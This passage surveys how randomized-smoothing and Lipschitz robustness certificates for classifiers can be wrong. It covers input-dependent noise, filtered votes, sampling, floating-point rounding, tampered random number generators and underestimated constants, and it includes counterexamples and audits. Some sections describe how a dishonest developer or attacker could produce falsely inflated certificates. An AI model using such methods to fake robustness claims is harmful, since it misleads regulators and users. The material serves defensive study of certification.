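The theorem has held up well. Later in 2019, two groups published a more general result that gives the same radius by a different argument. They showed that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, so moving the input by a distance d changes Φ⁻¹(p₁) and Φ⁻¹(p₂) by at most d/σ each. The researchers who found the errors described below also use the theorem in their corrections. The original paper states explicitly that σ does not change with the input.

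### Noise chosen separately for each input

Using a single noise level for all images is a compromise between accuracy and certified radius. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, measured 85.1% accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.12 and 67.4% with σ = 0.50. But low noise also limits the radius. With 100,000 sampled votes, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius slightly below 4σ, which is less than 0.5 for σ = 0.12. An image far from any decision boundary could tolerate more noise and so get a larger radius, while an image close to a boundary needs less noise.

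Alfarra and colleagues (2020), Eiras and colleagues (2021) and Chen and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed searching for the best σ for each test image. Alfarra and colleagues' program adjusts σ step by step to increase the estimated radius, then samples votes at the final σ and puts the result into the standard formula. They reported significant gains over fixed noise.

The formula covers a nearby input only if the system uses the same σ there. But when an attacker submits a changed image, the system searches again and may settle on a different σ. Suppose a classifier with one input answers "yes" between −1 and 1 and "no" elsewhere, and the system chooses whichever of σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 gives the larger radius:

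| Input | Noise σ | Winning label | Vote (%) | Radius from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | yes | 95.4 | 0.845 |
| 0 | 2 | no | 61.7 | 0.596 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | 84.0 | 0.497 |
| 0.5 | 2 | no | 62.8 | 0.653 |

At input 0, the system chooses the lower noise and certifies "yes" up to a distance of 0.845. At input 0.5, it chooses the higher noise and certifies "no" up to 0.653. Each input lies inside the region certified for the other, so both certificates are false.

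Súkeník and colleagues concluded that the results of all three papers were not trustworthy. They were proposing a rival method, but Alfarra and colleagues also pointed out the problem in a later version of their own paper and changed the method. None of the three had passed peer review when Súkeník and colleagues examined them.

### How much the noise can vary

Súkeník and colleagues then worked out what a valid certificate would require. When two inputs use different noise levels, the worst set is a ball, or everything outside a ball, instead of a region with a flat boundary. This makes a great difference for images, because the length of Gaussian noise hardly varies in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the noise has a length of about 55.4σ, with a standard deviation of 0.7σ. If one input uses noise of σ and another uses 0.95σ, the lengths cluster around 55.4σ and 52.7σ,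 with very little overlap. A base classifier could use this difference to give different answers at the two noise levels, even if the two inputs were identical. The proof has to cover such a classifier because it assumes nothing about the base classifier f.

The resulting theorem limits how different the noise levels may be. Suppose the input to be certified uses noise σ₀ and its winning label has probability p, while a second input uses lower noise σ₁. In a simplified form of the theorem, the method cannot certify the second input, however close it is, if

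σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − p)/N)),

where N is the number of values in the input. A slightly stronger version of the theorem gives a minimum ratio of 0.953 for CIFAR-10 when p is 0.999, and 0.994 for ImageNet, whose images are much larger. With fixed noise of 0.5, a vote of 99.9% certifies a radius of about 1.5. To certify a radius of just 1 with varying noise, a system must not use noise below 95.3% of the original level anywhere within that distance. In practice the levels have to be closer still, because the attacker also gains from moving the input.

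Súkeník and colleagues also proved that this approach never certifies a larger radius than fixed noise would with the same σ and the same vote at an input, so any benefit has to come from choosing a better σ for that input.

Their own method limits how fast the noise can change. If σ can rise or fall by at most a factor of e^(rd) over a distance d, the program can compute the lowest and highest noise an attacker could encounter at each distance. It certifies the largest radius at which A still wins at both extremes. They set r to 0.01 or 0.02, so σ could change by roughly 1% or 2% per unit of distance. They used more noise for images far from their nearest neighbours in the training set.

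The improvement was small. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, certified accuracy was higher than with fixed noise at base noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25 but generally lower at 0.50. Accuracy on unchanged images did not differ significantly. Even on artificial data designed to suit the method, the benefit disappeared as the number of dimensions grew. In 6 dimensions, accuracy rose from 94.6% to 96.3%, but in 400 dimensions it was 62.3% with either kind of noise. Anderson and colleagues also found no notable improvement in certified accuracy over conventional smoothing.

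### Keeping the noise constant nearby

A different repair lets σ vary widely between distant inputs but keeps it constant within each certified region. Wang and colleagues (2021) divided the input space into regions, each with its own σ, and confined every certificate to a single region. Alfarra and colleagues used a very similar strategy in their corrected version. These systems have to store the regions they create as inputs arrive.

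As a result, the answers can depend on the order of the inputs. In the example above, if 0 arrives first, the system stores a region with σ = 0.5 that extends to 0.845. The input 0.5 then falls inside this region and receives "yes". If 0.5 arrives first, the stored region has σ = 2 and includes 0, which then receives "no". The certificates no longer contradict each other within one run, but an attacker who controls the order can influence the answers. Súkeník and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition camera at the entrance to a high-security building. The camera would have to keep the same memory for its whole working life, because restarting it would let attackers get around certificates from the previous session.

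Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, call such corrections ad hoc and warn that errors may spread from one output to the next. They classify text and add noise by randomly deleting words or word fragments, at a rate that depends on the text's length. They wrote a new proof for this kind of noise instead of adapting the Gaussian formula. The proof limits how much the vote can differ between two texts, given their lengths and the longest sequence they share. A program can therefore check every possible combination of insertion, deletion and substitution counts without examining each altered text.

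For images, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, removed the need for memory by certifying the choice of noise as well. Their system has two stages:

1. A smoothed classifier with fixed noise chooses a level σ from a short list. The standard theorem gives a radius within which this choice cannot change.
2. A second smoothed classifier labels the image using the chosen σ, and the theorem gives a radius for the label.

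The final certificate covers the smaller of the two radii. Inside it, the second classifier uses the same σ everywhere, so the 2019 theorem applies unchanged. In the example, the preferred noise level switches between 0.35 and 0.4. A first stage that switched at the same point could certify its choice at 0 only up to that point, so the false radius of 0.845 would shrink to less than 0.4. Each stage has a small chance of a sampling error, and the sum of the two chances is an upper limit on the chance of such an error in the whole system.

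Sun and colleagues attribute this flexibility to using the Lipschitz proof instead of the Neyman–Pearson argument. The choice of proof probably matters less than they suggest, because the limit that Súkeník and colleagues found applies only to pairs of inputs with different noise levels, and the two-stage system never uses one such input to certify the other.

Sun and colleagues still use the search that made the earlier certificates invalid, but they run it on the training images. They find the σ that gives each image the largest radius and train the first stage to predict it. A poor prediction may reduce the certified radius, but it cannot make the certificate false. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, certified accuracy was 15.6% higher in relative terms than with earlier input-dependent methods at a radius of 0.5, and 20.0% higher at 0.75. Running both stages takes about 60% more computation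 than ordinary smoothing.

### Votes counted only among retained copies

The other modification changes how the votes are counted and leaves the noise alone. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed it in *AuditVotes*, mainly for graph neural networks, but also extended it to images. Graph neural networks classify items connected by links, such as accounts in a payment network. The base classifier gives a confidence score with each prediction, and the program discards the noisy copies with low scores. Confident predictions are more often correct, so the remaining votes tend to agree more, and the formula returns a larger radius.

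Lai and colleagues state that certified robustness still holds with any filter that uses only the noisy copy. Their theorem for images uses the standard formula but defines p₁ and p₂ as shares of the retained votes. They report that filtering raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 19.6%. The paper is in the proceedings of CCS, a computer security conference in November 2026.

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, showed that this substitution is invalid. The smoothing proof tracks how the probability of a fixed set of noisy inputs changes when the attacker moves the input. With a filter, that set contains the inputs that the program both keeps and labels A. If the filter discards nine copies out of ten and the program labels nine-tenths of the rest A, A's vote share is 0.9 but the set's probability is only 0.09. The vote share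 is this probability divided by the probability of being kept, which also changes when the attacker moves the input, and the proof does not cover such a ratio.

Their simplest counterexample has one input, two labels and σ = 1. The base classifier answers "left" for negative numbers and "right" for positive ones, and its confidence exceeds 0.9 only when the number is below −1 or above 1. The filter discards everything in between. For an input of −0.1, the probabilities are:

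- retained and labelled "left": Φ(−0.9) = 0.184
- retained and labelled "right": Φ(−1.1) = 0.136

"Left" therefore wins 0.184/0.320, or 57.6%, of the retained votes, and the formula gives a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.576) = 0.191. But the classifier and the filter are symmetric around 0, so the winning label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. At 0.01, which is 0.11 away and inside the claimed radius, "right" wins 50.8% of the retained votes.

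The error grows as the filter becomes stricter. If the filter discards everything between −3 and 3, it retains only about 0.3% of the copies of the input at −0.1. "Left" gets 65.9% of the retained votes, so the formula gives a radius of 0.41, but the label still changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues prove that for any vote share between 50% and 100%, some filter produces that share with the decision boundary arbitrarily close to the input. Vote shares among retained copies therefore cannot guarantee any positive radius on their own.

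### A valid radius for filtered votes

The correction keeps the filtered classifier as it is and changes only the probabilities that go into the formula. Let s_A be the probability that a noisy copy is both retained and labelled A, and s_B the largest such probability for any other label. Both describe fixed sets, so the original proof applies to them. If the attacker moves the input by a distance d, then

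- the probability for A is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(s_A) − d/σ)
- the probability for any competitor is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(s_B) + d/σ).

A stays ahead as long as the first value is larger than the second, which means that d must be less than

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B)).

The vote shares at the new input are these probabilities divided by the probability of being retained there. The divisor is the same for every label, so A stays ahead and the filtered classifier still returns it. In the counterexample, the radius is ½(−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1, the exact distance to the boundary. The stricter filter gives the same radius, ½(−2.9 + 3.1) = 0.1.

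Computing this radius requires no extra runs of the network, only dividing each count by the total number of noisy copies instead of the number retained. Sheikholeslami and colleagues treated rejection as a separate output in 2022 and certified the resulting probabilities, so a sound way to handle discarded votes existed before *AuditVotes* appeared.

Khilji and colleagues prove that the original substitution is valid whenever the filter retains a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A filter that keeps only numbers between −1 and 1 meets this condition. Confidence filters usually don't, because they remove the uncertain region between the labels and leave separate pieces on either side.

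The objection also does not apply to every change a designer might make to the noisy copies. In another step, *AuditVotes* removes unlikely links from each noisy graph and adds likely ones before classification. This step can count as part of the base classifier, and the smoothing theorem allows any base classifier.

For some non-convex filters, Khilji and colleagues obtain larger valid radii by limiting how widely the retained noise can spread. They tested this on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set for the same task, with a filter designed to satisfy the limit. At a radius of 0.2, the new calculation certified 892 images correctly, compared with 725 for the one based on s_A and s_B and 948 for smoothing without a filter.

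### The audit of AuditVotes

Khilji and colleagues also tested the image code and trained network that Lai and colleagues had released. The network is a ResNet-110 with σ = 0.25, and the filter keeps copies with a confidence above 0.9. For each image, the audit drew 100 noisy copies to select a label and another 10,000 to estimate its probabilities, and it used the same copies for every calculation. The table gives the percentage of images counted as correct and certified at an l2 radius of 0.5 under each calculation. CIFAR-10.1 is another newer test set.

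| Test set | Filtered, shares of retained votes | Filtered, corrected calculation | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10,000 images) | 60.07 | 32.02 | 39.17 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (2,021 images) | 44.14 | 17.52 | 23.95 |

Filtering appears to raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 21 points under the original calculation, but lowers it by about 7 points under the corrected one. Khilji and colleagues also compared nine thresholds on separate development data and found that not filtering worked best.

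The filter retained an average of 49% of the copies on CIFAR-10, which helps explain the large difference. For σ = 0.25, the original calculation gives a radius of 0.5 when A's share of the retained votes can be shown to be at least 97.7%. About 300 retained copies are enough if they all agree, even if the filter has discarded the other 9,700. The corrected calculation requires about 80% of all 10,000 copies to be both retained and labelled A.

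Many images that lose their certificate may still be robust at 0.5, so the gap between 60.07% and 32.02% doesn't measure the share of false certificates. To check whether any certificates were false, Khilji and colleagues attacked 128 images chosen without looking at the network's output. For 12 of them, they found a changed image inside the claimed radius with a different winning label.

These labels come from random votes, so a label could appear to change by chance. The audit therefore checked each pair of images with fresh noise and limited the chance of any error among the confirmed cases to 0.1%. The distance between the original and changed images was 86% to 99% of a cautious estimate of the claimed radius. Nine of the 12 original images were among the 80 that the filtered classifier had labelled correctly with a positive radius. The search may have missed counterexamples for other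 images, and the group was too small and specific to estimate how common false certificates are across the dataset.

The audit is a preprint that covers one trained network at one noise level. Its central claim is easier to verify than its measurements, because anyone can check the one-dimensional counterexample by hand. Khilji and colleagues have also published their code and results. The July 2026 version of *AuditVotes* still contains the disputed theorem, but it predates the audit, so it does not show how Lai and colleagues would respond.

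### The graph certificate

The audit did not test the graph certificates that are the main subject of *AuditVotes*. Their calculation is different because the noise randomly adds and removes links instead of shifting numbers. But the graph theorem also replaces the probabilities of fixed sets in the unfiltered proof with shares of the retained votes, and a small example shows that this substitution can fail here too.

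Suppose a graph has three nodes and no links, and noise adds or removes each of the three possible links with probability 0.2. The filter keeps only the empty graph, which the classifier labels A, and the two graphs that contain link 1 and exactly one other link, which it labels B. The empty graph has probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and the other two have probability 0.032 each, so A wins 0.512/0.576, or 88.9%, of the retained votes.

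If an attacker adds link 1, the probability that a noisy graph lacks it falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Lai and colleagues use a linear program to find the worst effect this could have on the vote. With 88.9% as A's starting probability, the worst case is that every graph without link 1 is labeled A, but these graphs account for only 80%. The remaining 8.9% must come from graphs that contain the link, which become four times as likely. A's new probability is therefore at least 0.2 + 4 × 0.089, or about 55.6%, so the theorem certifies the label. But each of the three retained graphs now has probability 0.128, and B wins by two votes to one.

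When the same linear program uses the joint probabilities of 0.512 and 0.064, A can fall to 0.128 and B can rise to 0.256, so it correctly gives no certificate. This shows that the theorem does not hold for every filter. Finding out how many of the published graph certificates are false would require a separate audit of the filters and networks that Lai and colleagues used.

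## Sampling and random numbers in smoothing certificates

Even when a smoothing formula suits the classifier, the program applying it must estimate the vote from random samples. The standard procedure is sound, but users can invalidate it by reusing votes or repeating tests. One group of researchers produced false certificates by exploiting rounding in computer arithmetic, and another inflated certified radii by tampering with a random number generator. Both demonstrations involve deliberate deception, and neither shows that these problems have falsified the certificates of ordinary smoothed networks.

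### From votes to a radius

Most papers follow the procedure in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*:

1. The program classifies a small batch of noisy copies, usually 100, and picks the most frequent label, A.
2. It classifies a fresh batch, usually of 100,000 copies, and counts the votes for A.
3. From this count it computes a lower bound on A's true probability, with an error probability α that is usually 0.001.
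4. If the bound is above one half, the program returns A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard method from 1934. It rules out any probability so low that A would have had at most a 0.1% chance of getting as many votes as it did. The program treats all the other votes as belonging to one competitor instead of estimating the runner-up separately. This can only make the radius smaller.

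If A's true probability is p, all 100,000 votes go to A with probability p^100,000. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives p = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, noise of σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.91. No classifier can get a larger certified radius from this many votes, even one that always answers A and so has an infinite true radius. Graphs of certified accuracy drop suddenly to zero at this radius.

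Extra votes raise the limit slowly. With σ = 0.5, it is 1.23 for 1,000 votes, 1.60 for 10,000 and 2.17 for a million. Sampling lowers the radius much less when the vote is not unanimous. If A gets 99,000 of 100,000 votes, the radius is 1.14, compared with 1.16 if the true probability were known to be 99%.

The certificate describes the label that would win with infinitely many votes, but a deployed system counts only a finite number. Near the edge of the certified region, an attacker may find an input on which the certified label is only just ahead. A prediction program designed to avoid errors will often abstain there, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* acknowledges. Even without an attack, its ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

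### False certificates in a test set

The error probability applies to the random noise that the program draws for one image. At an error probability of 0.001, the expected number of false certificates in 10,000 is at most ten, but the actual number can be higher. If every certificate carried the full risk and the program drew separate noise for each image, the chance of more than 20 false certificates would be about 0.16%. The number of false certificates is probably much lower in practice, because the slack in smoothing radii keeps many certificates true even when the program overestimates the vote.

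A Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error probability among all 10,000 certificates to limit the chance that any of them is false. With α = 0.0000001 for each image, that chance is at most 0.1%, and the largest possible radius at σ = 0.5 falls only from 1.91 to 1.80. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* does not apply this correction and calls its results "approximate" certified accuracy. It gives a method for converting them into a bound for the whole test set and reports that the difference is negligible when α is small.

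### Reusing votes and stopping early

Step 2 needs a fresh batch. Suppose an input lies exactly on the boundary of a linear classifier with two labels, so that each label has a probability of 50% and any positive radius is false. If the program chooses a label beforehand, it issues a false certificate at most 0.1% of the time. If it instead picks whichever label leads in the large batch and tests that label on the same votes, a chance lead for either label can produce a false certificate, so the limit doubles to 0.2%. With ten labels, the corresponding limit is 1%. The program can still use a single batch if it computes a bound for every label and divides α among them. Khilji and colleagues divide the error probability this way for filtered votes, where the calculation needs several bounds at once.

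Repeating the test weakens the guarantee more. If a user reruns the procedure on this input with new noise until it returns a certificate, up to a limit of 100 runs, the probability of getting a false certificate is up to 9.5%. A program that recalculates the ordinary bound after every vote and stops at the first success is certain to certify the input eventually, because chance fluctuations sooner or later exceed any fixed confidence limit.

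*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) sets out legitimate reasons to stop sampling early or to continue. Ten votes may be enough to show that an image won't be certified, so the other 99,990 are wasted. Or 100,000 votes may fall just short of a certificate, but the program has already used its whole error probability, α, and can't run another test. Horváth and colleagues dealt with this in 2022 by allowing up to four attempts, with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 votes, and giving each a quarter of α.

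Voráček uses confidence sequences, which provide a bound after every vote, with at most an α chance that any of these bounds is wrong. One version updates the bound only when the number of votes has doubled. The first update gets half of α, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on, and these shares add up to α.

The other version treats the votes as a betting game. A gambler bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if A's probability were exactly one half. She divides her money between A and the other labels according to a running estimate of their vote shares. If the odds are fair, the chance that she ever multiplies her money by 1,000 is at most 0.1%, so if she does, the program can reject a probability of one half at α = 0.001. When every vote goes to A, she reaches this target on the 13th vote. A single test planned in advance would need 10 unanimous votes, so checking after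 every vote takes only three more here.

Voráček tested both versions on a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1. The betting version needed an average of 531 votes to decide whether a radius of 0.5 was certifiable, compared with 635 for the doubling version and 1,976 for Horváth and colleagues' method. At a radius of 2, the averages were 2,130, 2,670 and 4,623. These reductions apply when the user chooses the radius in advance. Finding the largest radius that the data support still takes many votes.

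Voráček also improves the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is looser than necessary because vote counts are whole numbers. The new version draws a random number, W, between 0 and 1 to interpolate between neighbouring bounds, so that the error probability is exactly α. For a unanimous vote, the bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n), where n is the number of votes. At W = 0.5, the radius in the earlier example rises from 1.91 to 1.92. But the radius grows without limit as W falls towards α, so a user who redrew W until it was small could claim almost any radius.

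### A cheaper guarantee that holds only on average

Voráček reduces the number of votes without weakening the guarantee for each input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* saves more computation by guaranteeing only an average over inputs. Its proxy certificates replace the vote over many noisy copies with a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence on a single noisy copy exceeds a threshold.

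The method sets the threshold using a sample of unlabeled, unaltered inputs from the same source as future ones. The threshold limits the rate of false approvals, in which an attacker has changed the label and the proxy still accepts the input. A smoothing bound extends this limit from unaltered inputs to attacked ones. For example, with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, the simplest version must keep the error rate on the unaltered sample below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or about 2.7%, to guarantee a rate of at most 5% under attack.

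In the ImageNet experiment with these settings, ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% of the images using 2,000 noisy copies of each, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. The proxy certified 56.11% with a single pass after the label was chosen. Running the full certificate on every image the proxy rejected raised the total to 72.35%, with an average of 779 passes.

The reported error rate of 2.29% is exactly the difference between 72.35% and 70.06%, so it appears to count images that the proxy approved and ordinary smoothing did not. Some of these images may be robust, and the rate of harmful approvals could therefore be lower.

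A 5% limit allows 500 false approvals in 10,000 inputs on average, compared with ten false certificates at α = 0.001. The errors can also fall on the same inputs every time, so a class that makes up 4% of the data could receive false approvals under every attack without breaking the guarantee. The limit is an average over possible calibration samples, so the error rate for a particular sample can exceed 5%. It also assumes that the original inputs come from the usual source, so it does not cover an attacker who submits only images from the vulnerable class. Ordinary smoothing limits the risk separately for each of those images.

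### False certificates from rounded noise

The smoothing theorem assumes that the noise can take any real value, but computers use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed that a base classifier can use this rounding to recognise which input a noisy copy came from.

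Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits. Adding noise of −1.88 to an input of 2.00 gives 0.12, but no available noise value gives 0.123. With an input of 0, noise of 0.123 gives exactly 0.123. A classifier can tell the two cases apart by subtracting 2.00 from the noisy value and adding it back. This returns 0.12 unchanged, but 0.123 − 2.00 rounds to −1.88, and adding 2.00 then gives 0.12 instead of 0.123.

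Voráček and Hein's classifier applies the same test with the number 210/255 and outputs "yes" if the test gives back the original number. With σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255 pass. The Clopper–Pearson bound then gives a certified radius of 1.9, and a looser bound still gives 1.26. But only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 pass, so the smoothed classifier outputs "no" there. The certificate is false because 0 is only about 0.82 from 210/255, which is within either radius.

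The effect is much stronger for images because a classifier can test every colour value. For one such classifier with σ = 1, the procedure certifies a radius of 3.81 around a chosen CIFAR-10 image, but raising 512 of the image's 3,072 values by one level, an l2 change of less than 0.09, cuts the share of "yes" votes to 20% or less. Voráček and Hein also built a classifier that correctly sorts 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images into two groups. It has a certified radius of 3 for each image, although each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

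This construction requires a dishonest developer who knows the test images. The developer could use the special classifier near those images and a normal network everywhere else, and present the certificates to a regulator. Voráček and Hein compare such a developer to the carmakers whose diesel engines detected emissions tests. For the ordinary networks they tested, Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between standard and corrected certificates, but they point out that the lack of a counterexample does not prove the standard certificates correct.

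The repair relies on pixel values being whole numbers. The program rounds each noisy value to a whole-number level and treats the rounding as part of the base classifier, which the theorem allows. It calculates the exact probability of each level once, using high-precision arithmetic, and converts these probabilities into thresholds. For each value, it then draws a random 64-bit integer and finds the noise by checking which thresholds the integer falls between, so it never uses floating-point addition. In the example with 0 and 210/255, the corrected program certifies a radius of only 0.6.

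For a ResNet-110 tested on 500 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy with the repair was always within 0.4 percentage points of the standard method's. The time per image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds when the program reused one set of noise for all images, and to 31.70 seconds when it drew new noise for each image. Reusing noise leaves the expected number of false certificates unchanged, but one unlucky set can affect many images. Reuse also requires that nobody chooses the images after seeing the noise.

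Claims to have broken a smoothing certificate need the same statistical care. Jin and colleagues reported floating-point attacks on smoothing in 2022, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce them. Voráček and Hein object that Jin and colleagues treated a bare majority in a finite sample as the classifier's true output. The attack also involved testing many candidate images without allowing for the chance that one would appear to succeed by luck.

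### Tampering with the random number generator

Voráček and Hein's repair still assumes a supply of fair random bits. Computers normally produce these bits with a pseudorandom generator, which calculates a fixed sequence from a starting number. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, examined an attacker who controls this generator but does not alter the network or the image. They cite as a precedent the Dual EC generator, in which the US National Security Agency placed a backdoor to weaken encryption.

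If the real noise is weaker than the formula assumes, the certified radius is too large. For the linear classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6, noise with standard deviation 0.2 gives the correct l2 radius of 0.2 at (1, 1). If the attacker secretly halves the noise, the share of "yes" votes rises from 84.1% to 97.7%, but the program still multiplies by 0.2 and reports a radius of 0.4.

Dahiya and colleagues altered PCG64, the default random number generator in the NumPy software library. NumPy turns each 64-bit integer from the generator into Gaussian noise. The lowest eight bits choose a slice of the bell curve, the next bit sets the sign, and the rest set the position within the slice. One attack changes some negative signs to positive. Another alters the slice bits so that more of the noise lies near zero.

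They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 votes each, and compared the radii with those from the original generator. The table shows the strongest and mildest settings of the two attacks. The frequency test, part of a suite from the US standards institute NIST, checks streams of a million bits for equal numbers of zeros and ones. NIST expects a good generator to pass at least 980 of 1,000 runs. The Shapiro–Wilk test checks whether 5,000 noise values look Gaussian, and a p-value below 0.01 counts as a failure.

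| Generator | Largest increase in radius | Radii increased more than 1.5 times | Frequency tests passed (of 1,000) | Shapiro–Wilk p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 991 | 0.203 |
| Signs changed, strongest | 81.2 times | 28% | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Signs changed, mildest | 18.1 times | 9% | 299 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Noise near zero, strongest | 40.7 times | 26% | 0 | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Noise near zero, mildest | 6.1 times | 7% | 309 | 0.045 |

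The largest increase, 81-fold, overstates the attack's usual power. With 10,000 votes and σ = 0.25, no radius can exceed 0.80, so that radius must have started below 0.01. The setting that produced this increase also failed both tests in the table decisively. Only the mildest version of the second attack passed the Shapiro–Wilk test. NIST's tests need long streams to detect it, because the pass rate drops clearly only above about 100,000 bits, whereas NIST's recommended minimum for these tests is 100.

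Dahiya and colleagues did not look for adversarial examples inside the inflated radii, so the share of false certificates is unknown. They rely on attacks from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, which succeeded on 17% of ImageNet images at 1.5 times the certified radius and on 53% at twice the radius.

Voráček and Hein suggest requiring a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. Dahiya and colleagues argue that even with such a generator, an attacker could interfere when software converts the secure bits into Gaussian noise. Voráček and Hein's integer method would probably weaken these particular attacks, because changing the lowest nine of 64 bits hardly ever moves an integer across a threshold. An attacker who knew about the method could bias the highest bits instead.

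Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing the finished noise as well as the random bits used to generate it, running several tests on about 100,000 values. Such tests can raise false alarms, and the unaltered PCG64 generator failed one at that sample size. Running the full NIST suite takes hours, so a system can't repeat it for every certificate.

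## Underestimated Lipschitz constants

Certificates for Lipschitz-bounded networks need no random samples, but they are valid only if the Lipschitz constant in the formula is at least as large as the true one. Several common ways of computing the constant underestimate it, which makes the certified radius too large. In the best-documented case, a published program certified a network's correct predictions on 98.42% of test images, although most of these images had adversarial examples within the certified radius. Researchers had altered the network to trigger a bug. On ordinary networks, the program's results were very close to those of a formally verified replacement.

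### From a constant to a radius

Suppose a network's list of scores, one for each label, has a Lipschitz constant of L in l2. Moving the input by a distance d then moves the list of scores by at most Ld. An attacker closes the gap between the top two scores fastest by lowering one and raising the other by the same amount. Each score then changes by Ld/√2, so the gap shrinks by √2Ld. The answer cannot change before the gap reaches zero, which gives the l2 radius that Brau and colleagues present as the standard certificate:

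R = (top score − runner-up score) / (√2 L)

A gap of 0.8 gives a radius of 0.566 if the Lipschitz constant L is 1 and 0.283 if L is 2. A program that uses 1 when the true constant is 2 reports twice the radius that the formula allows, and the certificate can be false. For example, a network with one input x and the two scores √2·x and −√2·x has a constant of 2. At x = 0.283 the gap is 0.8, and a step of 0.3 towards zero changes the answer, although 0.3 is within the reported radius of 0.566.

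Small errors can also build up, because programs usually multiply the layers' constants. If every estimate in a 32-layer network is 1% too low, the product is about 28% too low and the certified radius 38% too large. Slack in the product may offset this error, since the layers seldom all magnify the same change by their maximum. However, designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks try to remove this slack by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector.

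### Power iteration and Gram iteration

The Lipschitz constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix M is the largest singular value of M, which is the most that M can stretch any vector. The power method mentioned earlier, also called power iteration, estimates this value by starting with a random vector v, repeatedly replacing it with MᵀMv, and measuring how much M stretches the result. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that M stretches most. Since M cannot stretch any vector by more than its largest singular value, the estimate approaches that value from below.

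Gram iteration approaches the largest singular value of a matrix M from above. It starts with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the largest singular value. It then replaces M with MᵀM and repeats this step. Each step squares the singular values, so the largest one accounts for more and more of the norm. After n steps, the bound is the 2ⁿ-th root of the final matrix's Frobenius norm.

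The table shows the results of both methods on a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its true Lipschitz constant is 2. Power iteration starts from the vector (0.1, 1), and the radii are for a gap of 0.8.

| Updates | Power iteration, estimate | Resulting radius | Gram iteration, bound | Resulting radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.015 | 0.557 | 2.236 | 0.253 |
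| 1 | 1.189 | 0.476 | 2.031 | 0.279 |
| 2 | 1.777 | 0.318 | 2.001 | 0.283 |
| 3 | 1.982 | 0.285 | 2.000 | 0.283 |

The first estimate from power iteration, about 1.01, nearly doubles the radius. Gram iteration starts with a radius that is too small and never produces one that is too large.

Running power iteration until the estimate settles can still underestimate the constant. Starting from the vector (0.001, 1), the first two estimates are 1.000002 and 1.000024, so a program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.0001 would report half the true constant. Starting from (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1 forever. A random starting vector makes these failures unlikely, and extra updates make them even less likely, but neither guarantees an upper bound.

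The Frobenius norm alone would be safe, but too loose for the program to certify anything. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that simple upper bounds of this kind overestimate the norm of each hidden layer in his networks by a factor of 4 to 16. Over all the layers, these factors multiply to between ten thousand and ten billion.

### Convolutions and attention

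Many image networks use convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in the image. A convolution's norm depends on its combined effect on many overlapping patches. Writing the kernel as an ordinary matrix and computing that matrix's norm is a shortcut that accounts for only a single patch.

A 3×3 kernel with nine weights of 1/3, applied to an image with one colour channel, has a norm of 1 when written as a row of nine numbers. But if every pixel has the value t and the convolution wraps around at the edges, every output is 9 × t/3 = 3t. The true constant is therefore 3, and the shortcut gives a radius three times too large. Multiplying the shortcut's constant by 3 makes it safe, because each pixel belongs to nine patches, so the patches together have at most nine times the squared length of the image, or three times its length.

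For convolutions that wrap around, Brau and colleagues describe the Lipschitz constant exactly. A Fourier transform, which splits an image into patterns of different spatial frequencies, turns the convolution into a separate matrix for each frequency. The constant is the largest norm among these matrices. In the example, the matrix for frequency zero, which describes the effect on a uniform image, has the largest norm.

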